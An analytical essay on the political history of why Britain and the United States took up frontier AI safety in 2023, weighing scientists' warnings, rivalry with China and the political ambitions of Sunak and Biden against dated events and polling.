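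Bruinsma and colleagues summarise a study by Xian and colleagues of English-language news articles about generative AI, most of them American. Coverage spiked around major technical breakthroughs and policy debates. American outlets gave more attention to business, while British and Australian ones concentrated on technology, regulation and security. That fits Britain's narrower interest in safety, but it doesn't show whether the press led politicians or followed them, since newspapers that write more during a policy debate are partly following politicians. Earlier research on Britain, also cited by Bruinsma and colleagues, found that the national press tends to lead the conversation on an issue while politicians and editors influence each other.

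There is a little evidence that the warnings influenced politicians directly. Ritchie and colleagues record that the Conservative MP Damian Collins referred to the pause letter in a Commons debate, arguing that companies should have to show that their systems were safe. In the United States, Alondra Nelson, who had run the White House science office until that February, instead credited "the chatbot moment" in The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs Godfather of AI cautions misuse of AI*. She said it had turned AI into a national and international conversation.

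### Earlier warnings, and experts who disagreed

In 2014 Stephen Hawking, then perhaps the most famous scientist alive, said that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. The same year, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the danger. Neither changed British policy. Ritchie and colleagues recount that a House of Lords committee considered superintelligent machines in 2018 and concluded that the real risks of AI were "far more mundane". If warnings from eminent people were enough to persuade governments, Britain and America should have turned to frontier AI risk years before 2023.

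Hawking was a physicist and Bostrom a philosopher, while the people who spoke out in 2023 had built the technology. That may be part of why leaders listened, but some builders had spoken before. Hogarth's essay quotes Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who in 2011 called AI his "number one risk for this century". Russell described a fatal accident with a superintelligent machine in a BBC lecture in 2021. Hinton was new to the cause and more eminent than Legg, and hundreds of people signed the extinction statement. The more important difference, though, is probably that by 2023 a minister could try a chatbot and find the warnings less like science fiction.

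The experts of 2023 also disagreed sharply. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, for work that underlies modern AI. Bengio signed the pause letter, which LeCun mocked. Its organisers cited a paper by Timnit Gebru and her colleagues as evidence of profound risks, but the research institute Gebru founded condemned the letter, called existentially dangerous AI "hype", and asked regulators to focus on transparency and exploitative labour. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, was upset that Hinton had not spoken out during his decade at the company, according to another Fortune report (2023).

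Sunak acknowledged this disagreement and argued that a contested risk of extinction still called for action, so the warnings may still have had an effect. But expert advice alone can't explain why he put extreme risks first, because Gebru was an expert as well as Hinton, and her advice would have led him towards the harms that his summit left to other forums. Something else must have inclined him towards extreme risks, perhaps the number of signatures, the people around him or the sort of summit he wanted to host.

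Sunak chose not to rush to regulate, so the experts who did share his concern got less than they asked for. Shortly before Bletchley, a group of leading researchers published a paper on extreme risks. Russell said in the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* that the paper called for "strict regulation by governments, not voluntary codes of conduct written by industry".

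### A separate cause or a channel

The warnings were partly a result of the new models. Hinton spoke out after changing his mind about digital intelligence, and Hogarth's essay reports that he had recently shortened his forecast for human-level AI, conceivably to less than five years. The pause letter called for a halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4 and cited OpenAI's technical report on it. Hogarth traced his "deep fear" to a February dinner where guests discussed ChatGPT. On this evidence, the scientists' role was largely to bring the capability shock to ministers' attention.

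The scientists presented a chatbot with obvious faults as an early sign of machines that people might be unable to control, an interpretation the product itself did not supply. Legg and Russell had held this view long before the chatbot existed, so the shock it caused may explain the timing of the warnings but not their content. TIME's *Stuart Russell* reports that Russell thought recent advances and leading scientists' expressions of concern had together "made governments receptive" to a message about safety.

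A later warning suggests that scientists' influence on leaders depends heavily on what they ask for. In October 2025 Hinton and Bengio signed another Future of Life Institute statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. In the institute's polling, 64% of Americans agreed that nobody should develop it until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. The scientists were just as eminent as before and the models were far more capable than GPT-4, but the following May *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) was still trying to show that a moratorium could be in a state's own interest. It said most critics thought a moratorium unfeasible because a country that stopped would fall behind its rivals.

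## The case that rivalry with China drove it

Officials in Washington feared falling behind China before ChatGPT was released. By 2022, senior officials in Biden's White House already regarded advanced AI as a strategic asset. A government that sees a technology this way will want to know who is building the most powerful systems, what those systems can do and whether a spy could steal them, and the executive order required companies to answer roughly these questions. On this account, the order continued a security policy that officials had been building since 2021, and the talk of safety in 2023 gave them another reason to do what they already wanted.

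### From a commission to the chip controls

The policy goes back at least to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a panel set up by Congress and chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Its *Final Report*, published in 2021, warned that China could overtake the United States as the world's leader in AI within ten years. The report called for the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in the most advanced chips, and to work with allies to restrict exports of the machines that make them. Jason Matheny, one of the 15 commissioners, joined the White House that year.

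Ben Buchanan, who also joined in 2021, describes the next step in an interview recorded in late 2025, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*. In 2020 Dario Amodei and the team that later founded Anthropic measured how AI improves with more computing power, and OpenAI's GPT-3 soon gave further evidence of this. That summer Buchanan, then a professor, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that American strategists should shift their focus from data to computing power. America also had an unusually strong position in chips, because the other important suppliers were in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, all of them friendly.

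Buchanan and a few like-minded colleagues spent two years persuading the rest of the government. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, backed them. He recalls in ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan* that he created a new directorate for technology and national security. In a speech on 16 September, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough, and that in advanced chips America had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

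Three weeks later, on 7 October 2022, the American government stopped Nvidia, AMD and other American companies from selling their best AI chips to China. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the controls a landmark in relations between the two countries. OpenAI released ChatGPT nearly eight weeks after the controls.

### From chips to the executive order

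One link between the chip controls and Biden's order is Buchanan, who became the White House's special adviser on AI in June 2023, according to Washington AI Network's *Exclusive Interview White House Special Advisor for AI Ben Buchanan* (2024). Another is the use of computing power as a measure. For officials who had spent two years treating it as the key to AI, it was an obvious way to decide which models to watch, and the order set its reporting threshold in arithmetic operations.

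The clearest link is a less famous part of the order, in which Biden told the commerce department to make cloud computing companies disclose foreign customers who were training powerful models. A Chinese company that cannot buy the best chips may still be able to rent time on them in an American data centre. When the department proposed detailed rules in January 2024, the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, linked them to the earlier export controls. "We use export controls on chips," she said, as the Taipei Times (2024) reports, and since those chips were also in American data centres, "we also have to think about closing down that avenue". The law firm Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024) adds that the proposal also carried out a 2021 executive order on cyberattacks, so part of it, too, predated ChatGPT.

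Rivalry explains this cloud rule better than it explains the reporting duty on American developers, which fell on companies such as OpenAI and Google, whose success keeps America ahead. The order required these companies to report how they guarded their models' weights, which an official worried about Chinese spies would certainly want to know. But it also required them to report the results of safety tests, which matter mainly to someone who thinks the model itself could be dangerous. The computing threshold doesn't prove much about motive, since anyone who believed that computing power drives AI progress would have thought of it, as British ministers had.

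### What Biden's officials have said

The most direct testimony that China came first is second-hand. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), a column from Biden's last days in office, reports that every background conversation its writers had with his senior officials came back to China. The officials also worried about other risks, including misinformation and lost jobs, but in private "every move, every risk was calculated to keep China from beating us".

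People sometimes admit in private to motives they leave out of speeches, so this account deserves some weight. But the columnists summarised unnamed officials, gave no dates, and described Biden's AI policy as a whole, including the chip controls, which were plainly about China. The account goes too far as an explanation of the executive order, because competing with China did not require the order's guidance on tenant-screening software.

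Buchanan has publicly played down the order's security content. In CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), an interview transcript, he says that the order dealt with health care, hiring, housing and "some national security, but not a ton". Bruce Reed, the Biden aide who led the work on it, seems to have seen big technology companies, rather than China, as the adversary. According to *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*, he and Biden believed that these companies had become arrogant and that Washington had let them.

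It is also unclear how far frontier AI motivated the chip controls. Sullivan says in The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) that even before ChatGPT he and his colleagues were convinced AI would "transform basically everything". In his 2022 speech, however, he listed AI alongside quantum computing, biotechnology and clean energy, and presented it as a field where the United States should lead, without mentioning dangerous models. Buchanan says officials justified the controls by citing nuclear weapons and codebreaking, and he thinks the policy made sense without any assumption about human-level AI. His interviewer at CSIS, Gregory Allen, pointed out that the legal justification for a rule need not include every reason officials had for it. Buchanan agreed that he had long thought frontier AI important, but would not speak for anyone else.

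Sullivan may have gone further in private. The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy* reports that in 2022 he gathered officials from across the government to plan for an AI arms race with China. They considered outcomes from trade wars to real wars, and possibly the arrival of artificial general intelligence. The results remain secret. If those officials discussed American models escaping human control, that would be good evidence that fear of catastrophe grew out of the rivalry before the public had heard of ChatGPT.

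Events in October 2022 count against this explanation. That month the Biden administration published both the chip controls and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Its officials were by then as worried about China as the explanation requires, and they responded by restricting chips. Their only measure for domestic AI was the Blueprint. They did not ask American companies to test their models for catastrophic dangers until the following year, so concern about China was evidently not enough to prompt that request.

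The chip controls were also binding, and the government imposed them even though Nvidia disliked them. Nine months later, the same White House settled for voluntary promises from the AI developers. The difference is partly legal, because existing law let the president restrict exports but gave him no ready-made system for licensing AI models at home. Even so, the government was more willing to confront an industry over China than over the safety of American companies' models.

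### China's invitation to Bletchley

Sunak invited China to the summit, against the wishes of hawks in his own party. If rivalry with China had driven the British government in the same way, he would probably have held a summit of allies. A Downing Street spokesman denied that the meeting was aimed at China or Russia, but this is weak evidence, because any host would say the same about a guest. The invitation is stronger evidence, because Sunak took a political risk to make it. Gill (2023) judged that he had "ridden out the controversy" it could have caused, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, written for the Institute for Government, a London think tank. Sunak was still seeking approval for the decision when he later interviewed Elon Musk, who called China's involvement "essential".

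Countries sometimes negotiate with a rival for competitive reasons. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear weapons while each prepared to fight the other, and the NSCAI commissioners, who were alarmed about China, still wanted talks with competitors about how AI might make a crisis more dangerous. Britain may therefore have cared about the rivalry even though China was at Bletchley, but China's presence counts against the simple version of the explanation, in which Britain took up AI safety to keep China behind.

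The invitation makes more sense if Sunak wanted Britain to be the country that brought the two AI powers together. Ritchie and colleagues note that a House of Lords committee had already proposed in 2018 that London host a global summit on the ethical use of AI by the end of 2019. They also explain why the role suited Britain, which lacks America's direct influence over the AI companies, the European Union's power over markets and China's economic weight. Britain could still offer others a place to meet. But the United States and its allies could already meet in forums such as the G7, so a British summit without China would have added less. With China there, Sunak could present the first major international declaration on AI safety signed by both the United States and China.

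Rivalry still matters in this version, but it was between America and China, and Britain stood to gain by acting as a go-between. The two powers would have had less use for a host if they had trusted each other. Gill doubted that Britain could play this role for long, and thought it was unlikely to lead a system of rules that included both countries.

### Why rivalry can argue for rules or against them

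Even in Washington, two officials who are equally worried about China can disagree about safety rules. Suppose an American company has trained a model that is very good at finding flaws in the software that runs power stations. One official might want the government to test it, insist on better protection for its weights and delay its release, because Chinese hackers could use it too. The other might want it released immediately, because every month of testing gives Chinese developers a month to catch up. They disagree about how dangerous the model is and how much a delay would help Chinese developers.

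Both arguments had influential supporters. Ritchie and colleagues recount that the commissioners who warned of China's rise also advised lawmakers to be cautious about regulation and to consider making existing rules more flexible. The investor Marc Andreessen told Sullivan that a national security adviser should worry about whether the world's AI applications ran on American or foreign technology, as well as about what could go wrong. Sullivan told Axios he thought this was "a very fair point".

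Buchanan answered that speed and safety mostly did not conflict. "You can go faster when you go safer," he told CSIS. His example was early railways, which had many accidents until companies and governments agreed on safety standards that let trains run faster as well as more safely. The comparison works better for standards that make a technology more reliable than for a rule that keeps a finished model off the market while a competitor releases one. Trump's officials, facing the same rival, mocked the idea of government review before release and later quietly revived it, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

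Fear of China is compatible with stricter rules, looser rules or none, so it cannot by itself explain why both governments turned to frontier safety in 2023. Officials also had to believe that the models themselves were becoming dangerous, and some may have believed this before the public did. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, Sullivan says that AI demonstrations early in his time as adviser made an impression on him, and that language models later changed his view of which technologies to keep from China. At least in his case, the rivalry was a reason to pay attention to AI, but his view of it changed because of the technology itself.

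### Why hacking and biological weapons came first

Rivalry better explains which dangers governments put first. In 2021 the commissioners had already warned that China, Russia and others were using AI to strengthen cyberattacks, and had asked for biosecurity to become a top priority in national security policy. Governments had specialists, secret intelligence and decades of experience in both subjects, but no department had comparable experience with AI systems that deceive their developers. Buchanan told CSIS that employees of AI companies had admitted knowing little about where AI and biology meet, and were grateful for help from experts at the departments of energy and defence.

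This helps to explain why security agencies took part so readily. Security officials sat on the British taskforce's advisory board from the start. The agencies could treat a powerful model as one more thing for an enemy to steal or misuse, without accepting any theory about superintelligence. Buchanan himself saw the danger this way. The podcast Geopolitics Decanted summarises his view: "Terminator AIs are not coming to kill us", but evil people using AI might. Fortune (2024) reports that Raimondo said it was very dangerous for models to reach "non-state actors or people that aren't our allies".

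Her phrase covers more than China. A terrorist who used a model to make a virus would be a threat even if China had no AI industry, so the fear of biological weapons came more from a general habit of thinking about enemies than from competition with one country. That fear also had other sources, such as OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 and Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grants.

Some people held both sets of concerns. Matheny and Buchanan, for instance, had both worked at CSET, which Open Philanthropy funded. Buchanan recalls in ChinaTalk that after the work on chips, Matheny asked how many other technologies offered a similar opportunity, and that officials eventually did something similar with biology equipment. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, attributes the worries behind the cloud rules to the security, intelligence and AI safety communities. Knowing that one of these officials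 argued for a clause in the order would therefore not establish whether he was worried about China, terrorists or the model itself.

Rivalry with China is weakest as an explanation for the governments' concern about loss of control. Both listed that danger, but a model could escape human control even if there were no rivalry. Sullivan, who had spent four years on competition with Beijing, told The Cognitive Revolution that he took existential questions seriously but found them "too imponderable at the moment", and preferred to work on nearer risks such as hacking and biological attack. He has since written, in Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, that a powerful system pursuing aims its creators did not intend could one day threaten humanity. He gives this as a reason for the United States and China to talk while they compete.

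## The case that leaders' political ambitions drove it

The last of the six explanations is that acting on AI risk was politically useful to leaders. A summit attended by both America and China, for example, was useful to Rishi Sunak as well as to Britain. Sunak and Biden could still have been sincere. Leaders have time for only some of the dangers they face, and on this account they gave more of it to AI in 2023 because they could gain a good deal by acting and had little to lose.

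### What Sunak stood to gain

Sunak took office in October 2022 without winning a general election, the third Conservative prime minister that year. A week before the Bletchley meeting, Gill (2023) wrote in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble* that Sunak had perhaps less than a year left in the job. Gill suggested Sunak might simply have decided that leading the world's response to AI was his best chance of a lasting legacy, and perhaps "a welcome distraction from more prosaic problems at home". That would explain why he hurried to organise an international conference before his own government had settled its domestic policy.

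Political ambition may also explain why Britain chose frontier risk. According to PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government's AI Safety Summit*, frontier risk was a gap in knowledge that Britain could fill, because the European Union and the United States had already begun to shape regulation. A conference on bias or privacy would have put Sunak in competition with the EU, which had been working on a law for more than two years. Few governments had yet claimed bioweapons and loss of control as their subject. This explains Britain's narrow focus better than the arrival of ChatGPT does. But PoliticsHome does not report who spotted the gap or when, and officials may have noticed that the subject was convenient only after choosing it.

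Brexit added to the appeal. In his second assessment, after the summit, Gill wrote that Britain would want to show it could provide just such a flexible alternative to a "rules-bound EU", although the alternative would carry less weight now that Britain was outside the larger trading bloc. Five days after announcing the summit in Washington, Sunak said at London Tech Week that he wanted Britain to be the geographical home of global AI safety regulation. But according to PoliticsHome, the advisory firm Global Counsel found that experts "poured cold water on the idea of a global regulator", and by late October Sunak was proposing an international panel of scientists instead.

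This required no Act of Parliament, and it also let Sunak put off resolving a conflict in his own views. Gill calls him a techno-optimist who had yet to reconcile his enthusiasm with his concern about extreme risks. The government's discussion paper, published before the summit, described the "overarching risk" as a loss of trust that would deny people the benefits of AI. If Sunak believed that, he could treat safety as a way to get the technology adopted. Gill thought Sunak would have seen the television coverage of the summit as a clear win because it dwelt on driverless cars and possible cures for cancer.

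However, the summit was a risky way to win prestige, and a leader who wanted only that could have chosen a safer subject. Leading guests confirmed very late, Emmanuel Macron and Olaf Scholz stayed away, and the invitation to China annoyed some of Sunak's own party. An EU official told PoliticsHome that international work on AI was already "a bit of a crowded space" and that the summit had perhaps not been needed, but added "why not?" Gill set out the case that legacy was a motive, but added that Sunak should "also be taken at his word" when he said the issue mattered.

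Timing is a more serious difficulty. A House of Lords committee had proposed a London summit on AI in 2018, but no prime minister had taken up the idea. By March 2023, Britain had been out of the European Union for three years, and Sunak was politically no stronger than he would be in June. Yet the white paper his ministers published in March barely mentioned catastrophic risk. The political ambition existed before the interest in AI safety, so something else must have made AI safety look like a good way to pursue it.

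### Blair, Hague and Labour

Other British politicians saw the opportunity too. In *A New National Purpose*, a report from the Tony Blair Institute, former Labour prime minister Tony Blair and former Conservative leader William Hague called AI a "tailor-made golden opportunity" for Britain to provide global solutions (Blair and Hague, 2023). They wanted the government's taskforce to report directly to the prime minister. They also proposed Sentinel, a national laboratory that would research and test safe AI and aim to become the "brain" of both a British and an international regulator. They argued that Britain's rules should go well beyond existing proposals, yet attract more firms and talent than the EU's.

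Blair and Hague's report came out on 13 June, six days after Sunak announced the summit, so its publication cannot have prompted the announcement. In February they had made a much broader case, that Britain could lead in science and technology. Sunak's AI Safety Institute later resembled Sentinel in testing advanced models, though he gave it no regulatory role.

Blair and Hague listed existential risk last among six kinds of danger from AI, and they devoted far more space to computing power, talent and how to reorganise Whitehall. They complained that Britain depended too heavily on a single American-owned company, Google DeepMind. A politician could evidently want a state laboratory for AI safety largely because it would make the country richer and more important. Since Blair and Hague came from opposite parties, the appeal of such a laboratory cannot have depended entirely on Sunak's own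 predicament.

Labour, then in opposition, also put pressure on Sunak. In July its technology spokeswoman, Alex Davies-Jones, worried that "the big players" would dictate rules in their own favour. By October Labour figures were accusing ministers of keeping them "in the dark" about the summit. *AI-pocalypse No*, from Labour Together, a think tank close to the party, mocked Sunak for gathering an elite group to imagine how AI could destroy human life while avoiding voters' real concerns.

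This kind of pressure gave Sunak a reason to be seen acting on AI, but not a reason to put the risk of extinction first. If he had been following Labour, he would have talked more about jobs and discrimination. The criticism may have broadened the summit's agenda a little. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told PoliticsHome that the original proposal was very much about existential risk and biosecurity, and that the government had added subjects such as misinformation over the summer.

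### The job at Anthropic

On the evening the summit ended, Sunak interviewed Elon Musk and did not challenge his prediction that work would become optional. Some commentators wondered whether the prime minister was thinking about his next employer. Gill reported a suggestion that Sunak might follow Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister, to Silicon Valley, and wrote that the idea "may or may not be in his mind".

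Two years later Sunak became a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic. At the time, former British ministers had to consult the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) before taking a job, and it considered whether the job might look like a reward for decisions in office. In its letter to Sunak, *Business Appointment Application* (2025), the committee concluded that this job could not reasonably be seen that way. Apart from any encounters at large events, Sunak had met Anthropic once, at the Downing Street discussion with three company heads on 24 May 2023. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about Anthropic. Sunak told the committee that the company approached him after he had stepped down as leader of the opposition, and that he would give the pay to a charity he and his wife had founded.

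The committee still barred Sunak from lobbying the British government for Anthropic or advising the company on government contracts for two years after he left office, and it limited his role to strategy, economics and geopolitics. It also acknowledged that he had introduced policies that "could be seen as beneficial to a company such as Anthropic".

Critics can fairly object that the committee relied heavily on what Sunak, the Cabinet Office and Anthropic told it. The committee was also looking for favours to one company, so it would not have counted a summit that raised the standing of the whole industry. A politician could hope for a career in technology without having a particular firm in mind.

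But the job would be weak evidence even if the committee had never looked into it, because it is about equally likely on either theory. Sunak had an MBA from Stanford, 14 years in finance and the contacts of a former prime minister, so AI companies would probably have wanted him whether he had spent 2023 looking for a future job or sincerely worrying about bioweapons. Anthropic, which presents itself as especially concerned with safety, had an obvious reason to hire a politician who already shared that concern. A record of Sunak discussing future work with an AI company before he announced the summit would be stronger evidence, but nobody has produced one.

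### Biden, Congress and the calendar

Biden's main political problem was Congress, which was still in the early stages of debating AI when he signed his executive order. Boak and O'Brien (2023) report in *Biden signing new AI order*, for the Associated Press, that he told his chief of staff, Jeff Zients, "We can't move at a normal government pace". An executive order let him set his own pace. At the signing ceremony, Biden described the order as bold action but added, "we still need Congress to act" (*Remarks on Signing an Executive Order*, 2023).

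Biden gave agencies between 90 and 365 days to carry out the tasks in the order, with the earliest deadlines for safety and security. The last deadline fell about a week before the November 2024 presidential election. Axios' *Biden administration hits AI executive order deadlines* (2024) pointed out that a Trump administration would find the order much harder to repeal if agencies had already finished most of the work. That is a plausible reason for haste, though a year is also an ordinary deadline, and the article appeared nine months after Biden signed the order. Trump later revoked the order despite the completed work.

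Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argues, in the institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order*, that Biden's unilateral move politicised AI and "derailed the bipartisan momentum" for a law. If he is right, the order helped cause the deadlock that is said to have prompted it. But Congress had other reasons to wait. In the week after the signing, Axios' *Poll* (2023) suggested that lawmakers might put off decisions until after the election because the public felt no urgency.

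Biden also regretted how slowly government had responded to social media, which had spread partly while he was vice-president. On 4 April, in *Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers* (2023), he said social media had shown the harm that powerful technologies could do without safeguards. He repeated the point in San Francisco on 20 June, in *Remarks in a Meeting With Business and Academic Leaders on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and mentioned social media again when he signed the order. Bruce Reed, the aide who led the work, had similar interests. He had been a lead negotiator of California's 2018 consumer privacy law, according to Common Sense Media's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI*.

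The comparison better explains why Biden wanted to act early than what he feared. In April and June, he followed it by calling for privacy legislation and a ban on advertising aimed at children. But concern about teenagers' phones alone would not have led anyone to ask companies whether their models could help make a nerve agent.

Divisions in Biden's party help explain why the order was so long. Boak and O'Brien describe "significant pressure from Democratic allies", including trade unions and civil rights groups, who wanted policy to address harms that were already happening. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *The Politics of Biden's New AI Order* (2023), thought the White House was trying to "paper over" tension between rival factions in Washington, some of them influential among Democrats. The order could include both guidance on tenant screening and a reporting duty for giant models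 because each satisfied some faction.

Biden was also courting donors. His June trip to San Francisco included fundraisers for his re-election campaign, one of them hosted by Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, as Boak (2023) reported for the Associated Press. Microsoft joined the voluntary promises a month later, but Biden then placed a legal duty on developers like it, so it is unclear what, if anything, the company gained from the fundraiser.

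### A laptop, a film and a former president

Several reports attribute Biden's interest in AI to things he saw. *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar* (Levy, 2024) reports that in March 2023 Prabhakar, his science adviser, brought a laptop into the Oval Office and showed him what AI could do. Biden had just given Bruce Springsteen a medal, so he asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit between New Jersey, Springsteen's home state, and Delaware, his own. He and Prabhakar then had it explain the case as if to a six-year-old and draft a Supreme Court brief. Quartz, summarising her account, gives his reaction as "Wow, I can't believe it could do that".

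Landers and Barr's ABC News article, *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (2023), dates a similar demonstration to April. This may have been a second session, or one of the dates may be wrong. There is little doubt that Biden saw such demonstrations, since Prabhakar and Reed have both described them on the record. Reed told Boak and O'Brien that the president was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" by fake pictures of himself and his dog, and by software that could clone a voice from three seconds of recording.

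The demonstrations had a narrower effect on policy. Prabhakar said that Biden already knew of the technology. When a reporter asked on 4 April whether AI was dangerous, Biden answered, "It remains to be seen. It could be." Boak and O'Brien connect the fake images and voices with his decision to prioritise labels on AI-generated material and his wish to protect older people from telephone fraud. None of these accounts describes anyone showing him a model that could help with a virus or a cyberattack. The demonstrations support the view that new products got leaders' attention, but they did not draw Biden's attention to catastrophic risks.

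At Camp David, Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine and kills its crew. The story was popular with newspapers, but Reed, who watched the film with him, was more careful than many who repeated it. "If he hadn't already been concerned", Reed said, Biden "saw plenty more to worry about". That sounds more like a joke than a claim about causes. The film opened in July, and officials were already telling reporters by 20 June to expect executive orders on AI, so it came too late to have started the work.

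Barack Obama's part was more substantial. *Barack Obama has been working for months* (2023) reports that his office and the White House both confirmed his involvement to the Washington Examiner. He had noticed the advances in AI in 2022 and raised them with Biden, who urged him to work with the administration, and the two discussed AI over lunch in June. Obama also spoke to company leaders, campaigners, academics and Schumer, according to Landers and Barr, and Zients called his advice "critical".

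Obama and Biden were on friendly terms, so their aides had good reason to describe both men's roles generously, and nobody has identified a clause in the order that Obama wrote or changed. An aide said Obama had pressed company leaders about bias and discrimination as well as national security, so his advice fits the order as a whole better than its section on extreme risks. His White House had also published a report on the future of AI in 2016, which makes his help in 2023 harder to explain as an election tactic.

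### Whether votes could have been the motive

If either leader was chasing votes, voters must have cared enough about AI for it to affect their choice. Pollsters asked about AI many times in 2023, and the answers depended heavily on the wording of the question.

When pollsters asked about AI directly, many people said they were worried. The share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, according to Pew Research Center figures in ABA Journal's *More Americans are concerned about AI's role in daily life*. In a poll reported by the Benton Institute (2023), 83% of American voters thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe. An advocacy group that favours caution commissioned that poll, but other polls found similar views. AI Impacts' collection of American polls from 2023 includes a YouGov question on which 56% supported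 a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development and 20% opposed it.

British opinion had moved too. In YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023), 17% of Britons named AI among the three likeliest causes of human extinction, up from 7% in February 2022, while 55% named nuclear war. The poll also found that 64% wanted the government to have contingency plans for threats from AI, about as many as wanted them for meteorites.

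When pollsters asked instead what mattered most to the country, AI almost disappeared:

- **Britain, October 2023.** In Ipsos' *Issues Index* (2023), 38% of people named the economy as an important issue, 35% inflation and 31% the health service. The published list runs down to animal welfare and the monarchy, each on less than half a per cent, without mentioning AI. Anyone who did name it would have fallen under "other".
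- **United States, autumn 2023.** Gallup (2024) has a category for the advancement of computers and technology in its question on the country's most important problem. Nobody's answer fell into it in October or November, and fewer than half a per cent did so in September and December.
- **United States, November 2023.** When Morning Consult and Axios offered people a list of 15 priorities, regulating AI came 11th. The Benton Institute's *AI Regulation is Not a Priority for Americans* adds that 27% called it a top priority, although 69% were concerned about AI.

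Leaders probably didn't expect many votes from an issue that so few people raised unprompted. Before the summit, Gill thought it "hardly likely to be a significant vote-winner", and afterwards doubted that voters had noticed it much.

The British polls make it especially hard to explain Sunak's focus on catastrophic risk as an attempt to please voters. In the week of the summit, YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* found that 18% of Britons thought first of humanity's survival when AI came up, while 50% thought of everyday effects such as those on jobs and society. The figures had hardly changed since May, despite months of warnings and speeches. If Sunak had wanted to please these voters, he would have held a summit on work. Biden's order, with its sections on workers, privacy and fraud, was closer to what American voters said worried them.

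A leader can still gain from an issue that decides no votes. In a Savanta survey, 76% of respondents thought it important that Britain host the summit, according to PoliticsHome's *Public Supports AI Safety Summit*, though 51% did not trust the government to make policies against AI's risks. Sunak could look statesmanlike with little risk. Because many voters were concerned about AI but few felt strongly about it, few were likely to punish him for stopping at voluntary promises.

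### Two leaders, two things to be compared with

Political ambition therefore best explains the form of the response, the last of the four questions. Both leaders used powers they already had, so neither had to win a vote on a new law. Sunak could invite people and spend money, and Biden could instruct agencies and invoke an old statute.

Political ambition also helps explain something the other explanations don't: why Britain, which focused more narrowly on extreme risk, imposed no legal duty, while the United States, which had a longer list of concerns, did. Sunak wanted Britain to look nimble beside the European Union, and a binding rule on frontier developers would have undermined that. Biden was being compared with Congress and with the government's earlier response to social media, both of which were faulted for doing too little. Another set of voluntary promises would have invited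 the same complaint.

Biden made his executive order on AI sound stricter than it was. At the signing, he said it would make companies "prove" that their most powerful systems were safe "before allowing them to be used", but it required only disclosure.

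## What the order of events in spring 2023 shows

Whatever Sunak and Biden hoped to gain from AI safety, someone must first have persuaded them that extreme risks were worth their time. The explanations differ on who did so and when. If company executives gave Sunak the idea, they must have reached him before he and his officials spoke of it. If the extinction statement changed his mind, he should have acted differently after 30 May. We can check such claims against dated documents, and for Britain the important ones date from the twelve weeks between the March white paper and Hogarth's appointment.

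| Date in 2023 | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March | Future of Life Institute | Dates its pause letter |
| 29 March | British government | Publishes the white paper |
| 4 April | Biden | Says AI "could be" dangerous |
| 13 April | Hogarth | Publishes his essay on "God-like AI" |
| 18 April | British government | Head of GCHQ briefs the Cabinet on AI |
| 24 April | British government | Announces £100 million for the taskforce |
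| 1 May | Hinton | Says he has left Google |
| 4 May | Harris and Biden | Meet four chief executives |
| 16 May | Altman | Asks the Senate for licences |
| By 19 May | Sunak | Calls for "guardrails" on his way to the G7 summit in Japan |
| 23 May | White House | Names existential risk in a research plan |
| 24 May | Sunak | Meets Altman, Hassabis and Amodei |
| 30 May | Center for AI Safety | Publishes the extinction statement |
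| 1 June | Biden | Says some scientists are "very worried" |
| 7 June | Sunak | Announces the summit |
| 12 June | Sunak | Says three companies will give early access to their models |
| 18 June | British government | Names Hogarth as chair and turns the taskforce to safety research |

### The first public mentions

The white paper and the pause letter were published at almost the same time. A Politico headline of 29 March, cited by the Institute for Government, mentioned both Britain's "light-touch" plan and Elon Musk's alarm. Ministers had little or no time to take the letter into account, so the white paper's brief treatment of existential risk doesn't show that they dismissed the letter's warning.

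Three weeks later, the head of GCHQ, Jeremy Fleming, and the government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, briefed the Cabinet on AI. *GCHQ chief warns ministers at Cabinet meeting of AI risks* (McGrath, 2023) reported that Sunak told ministers AI could be one of the most important areas of policy in the next few years, for both the economy and national security. The only specific risk Downing Street mentioned afterwards was disinformation. When a reporter asked whether ministers had considered a threat to humanity's existence, Sunak's spokesman said the government was "well aware of the potential risks posed by artificial general intelligence".

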